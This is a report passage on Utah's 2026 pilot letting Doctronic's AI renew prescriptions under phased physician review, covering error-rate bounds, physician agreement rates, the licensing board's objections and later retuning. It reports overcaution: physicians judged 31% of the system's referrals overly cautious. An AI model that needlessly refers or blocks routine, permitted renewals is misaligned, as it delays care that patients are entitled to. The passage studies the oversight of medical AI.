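The clearest public example is a Utah pilot, launched in January 2026, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it. In the third, clinicians review a random sample. The system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it leaves the first phase, but the letter gives no numerical threshold. The Utah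 Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the system's decisions to accept or deny renewals.

According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the first phase covers 250 patients and the second covers the next 1,000. If reviewers found no serious errors in the first 250, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 1.2% of patients. If they found none in all 1,250, it would be 0.24%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which would add only about 100 reviewed patients and give a bound of 0.86%.

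In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information. A second physician reviewed these cases and disagreed with most of the requests, so at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations. The intervention rate is therefore 9% if every request for more information counts, or 3% if only recommendations that neither physician approved count. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review.

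The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. This is weak evidence about how the system would perform alone, because physicians could stop a harmful renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The disagreements between physicians and the system are more informative, and Doctronic rated the risk in those reported as minor to moderate at most.

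Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first phase. By October, the state's experiment also included pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

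The people running the pilot may also have to decide how much of their evidence still applies after the system changes. The system referred 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But the 91% agreement rate comes from the more cautious version, and the additional approvals would be cases that version would have referred. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* that once an AI system is in use, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it received at the start.
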